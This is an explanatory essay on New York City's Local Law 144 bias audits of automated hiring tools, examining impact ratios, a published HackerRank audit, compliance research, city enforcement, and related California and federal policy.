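An employer may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least 10 days in advance, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. The employer has these duties even when a vendor built the tool and holds the data. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

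The law applies only if the employer relies heavily on the tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules cover employers that use the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way. Suppose two employers use the same AI-scored writing test. The first gives the test 40% of the weight and an interview and work history 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the test 30% and the others 35% each, so it doesn't need one, even though any bias in the scorer is the same.

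The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. This can understate the difference in who gets selected. If two groups of equal size have bell-curve scores with averages 0.25 standard deviations apart, about 45% of the lower-scoring group and 55% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. But an employer that interviews only the top tenth would interview about 8% of the lower-scoring group and 12% of the other, a ratio of 0.64.

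The ratio does not adjust for ability, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum for it. The law does not require an employer that publishes a bad result to fix the tool or stop using it, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The law also does not require results by first language, age or disability. An audit of this kind would probably have missed the fault in the invented scorer. If group A made up a fifth of the candidates counted as Asian, its loss of 0.15 standard deviations would lower the Asian average by only 0.03. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

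Employers may pool their data with data from other employers that use the same vendor's tool, which can hide differences between jobs. For example, a tool might pass 30% of women and 50% of men who apply for sales jobs, but 70% of women and 60% of men who apply for office jobs. With equal numbers of applicants, the combined rates are 50% for women and 55% for men. The combined impact ratio is 0.91, but the ratio for sales jobs is 0.60. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study of how hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

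According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor can also exclude certain periods from the data, as long as the published summary discloses this.

### What can a candidate learn from a published summary?

HackerRank sells coding tests that employers use to choose programmers. Its plagiarism detector predicts whether a candidate had outside help and flags suspicious attempts for the employer to review. HackerRank (2024) published a summary of a bias audit of the detector by the auditing firm BABL AI. The audit counts a candidate as "selected" if the detector doesn't flag them. The flag rates below are calculated from the published selection rates.

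| Group | Candidates | Not flagged | Flagged | Published impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 1,127 | 86.0% | 14.0% | 1.000 |
| Asian | 1,184 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 0.971 |
| White | 1,797 | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0.900 |
| Black or African American | 1,070 | 76.2% | 23.8% | 0.866 |

Every ratio is above 0.80, but the detector flagged candidates counted as Black 1.7 times as often as those counted as Hispanic. That gap is nearly six standard errors, far too large to be due to chance, though it could reflect a real difference in cheating.

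HackerRank also had to use software to guess each candidate's race and sex from their name, so the true differences may be larger. The analysis left out 1,053 people of unknown race.

Some of the figures contradict each other. Dividing 0.762 by 0.860 gives 0.886, not 0.866. A second table, which splits the groups by sex, lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women, but the first lists only 1,070 Black candidates in total. The detector flags White candidates more often than Asian candidates in the first table and less often in the second. These may be errors in copying the tables to the web page, but an Asian candidate who reads it can't tell which rate is right.

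The auditor, BABL AI, gave an overall verdict of "PASS", but HackerRank did the testing itself in May 2023, more than 14 months before BABL AI signed the opinion. BABL AI inspected documents, interviewed staff, observed some of the analysis and checked samples of the data. It expressly did not certify the detector as "bias-free" or decide whether the law applies to it, although a candidate could easily take "PASS" to mean that the detector is fair.

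A candidate can learn from the page that the detector exists, that employers are supposed to review its flags, and that flag rates differed between groups. The page gives no estimate of how often the detector flags honest people, and no results for age, disability or national origin.

### Why a missing audit proves little

Few candidates would find an audit report. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

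These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may have broken it, but it may also not use AI, or may give its tool too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have published a report that the students couldn't find. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and an outsider has no way to check. The city keeps no central register of audits. Much of the doubt would disappear if every employer that uses such a tool had to say so publicly, including those that consider themselves exempt.

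The study also covers only the law's first few months, and its sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the 5% figure may not describe other employers or current practice.

The audits that employers publish probably show better results than the ones they don't. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.80. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool that the law covers and then declined to publish the audit. One employer took down a report with low ratios before the study began, for unknown reasons.

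Interviews are weaker evidence than a count of all audits, but employers have a clear motive to withhold bad results, because a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. Employers also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of those were for Indigenous people.

### How well has the city enforced the law?

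The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had been given no new resources to become one (Mayuga's *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said the agency had not received many complaints.

That may be because complaints did not reach the agency. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the agency. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers obey the law.

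The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has established that all 17 were breaches. But the comparison misses any employers that ignored the law completely, because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits.

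The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor the yearly audits and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

New leadership may change this. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city agency he now leads has a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and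 protections*. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

Employers now have more reason to expect an inspection, but an employer that publishes a proper audit showing a very low impact ratio still complies with Local Law 144.

### California rewards evidence

California's new privacy rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, give businesses a different reason to test for bias. A business that lets an automated system make admission or hiring decisions must normally allow people to opt out or to appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan describes an exemption for a tool used only to assess ability to perform, if it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

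The exemption could save an employer a lot of work. If 10,000 people apply and 10% opt out of an automated writing test, the employer has to assess 1,000 people some other way and then compare results from two different processes. To defend its use of the exemption, the employer would want evidence beyond an impact ratio, which doesn't show whether the scores reflect a skill the job needs or whether equally able people from different groups get similar scores.

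However, a business can avoid the rules without any such evidence, because they apply only if no person is properly involved in the decision. A reviewer counts as properly involved if they understand the output, consider it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. An employer could appoint such a reviewer and never check the tool for bias.

The rules also exclude many smaller businesses. They cover a business only if it has annual revenue of at least about $28 million, handles the personal data of at least 100,000 people or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing data. Unlike Colorado's law, California's privacy law generally excludes non-profits, which include many testing organisations and universities.

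### Federal policy on unintended discrimination

Federal civil rights law has given US employers another reason to audit their tools. Under its disparate impact provisions, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group without a good business reason, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Federal agencies confirmed in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that existing law applied to automated systems.

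The federal government has since changed its position. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC's) disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office would limit liability to practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and it considers aptitude tests presumptively job-related, according to the Courthouse News report *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). In October the White House was reviewing the EEOC's proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

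The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and the disparate impact provisions remain in the Civil Rights Act, so rejected applicants can still sue. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated systems. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying that law to hiring technology.

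Under the new policy, publishing a low impact ratio is less likely to bring a federal investigation, so employers have less reason to hide it. But they also have less to gain from auditing for a problem that federal regulators are unlikely to pursue.

The policy also affects which kind of audit is useful. The Justice Department objects that the guidelines pressure employers into race-based decisions, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. An employer is therefore safer correcting a scoring error than a low pass rate, as was the case after *Ricci v. DeStefano*, and an impact ratio can't show such an error.

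### Who should carry out the audit?

New York's rules bar people from auditing a tool if they helped develop or distribute it, work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a direct financial interest in either. The case for this independence is that staff who want to launch a scorer on time may choose the formula that makes it look fairest, or decide that an inconvenient gap between groups doesn't matter.

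The client chooses and pays the auditor. BABL AI states that its fee doesn't depend on its verdict, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though any auditor may hope for repeat business. Wright and colleagues point to research on air pollution that found that both outside auditors and the firms they checked reported false data.

An organisation's own measurement staff have the essays, human ratings and candidates' background data, and they know how to separate rater error from bias. Outside auditors often lack access to these data. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's system and training data. An auditor who receives only pass rates can calculate little more than an impact ratio.

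The errors in HackerRank's published tables show that an outsider's signature isn't enough. It would be better for measurement staff to run the audit to a plan fixed in advance, and for an outsider to recalculate the results from the raw scores and have some answers rescored. An outsider chosen by a regulator or accreditation body would have less reason to please the owner.

### Has any audit led to a repair?

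There is no well-documented case of an employer or vendor repairing a tool because of a Local Law 144 audit. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't know whether the law was reducing discrimination. The Comptroller found that the city hadn't checked whether employers fixed the problems after its few enforcement actions. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use AI hiring tools for New York jobs but used them elsewhere.

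Some vendors may have corrected bias without disclosing it. A vendor whose tool got a ratio of 0.70 could fix it, pay for a second audit and publish only the second result. The high ratios in the published reports are consistent with this, but also with employers hiding unfavorable audits. A duty to publish every audit, including those of versions no longer in use, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

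Compulsory audits didn't produce the clearer examples of correction in testing, such as the limits that two high-stakes programmes put on machine scores and the rescoring of essays in Massachusetts. In both cases, someone could compare a machine's score with a human judgement of the same essay. Local Law 144 doesn't require such a comparison.
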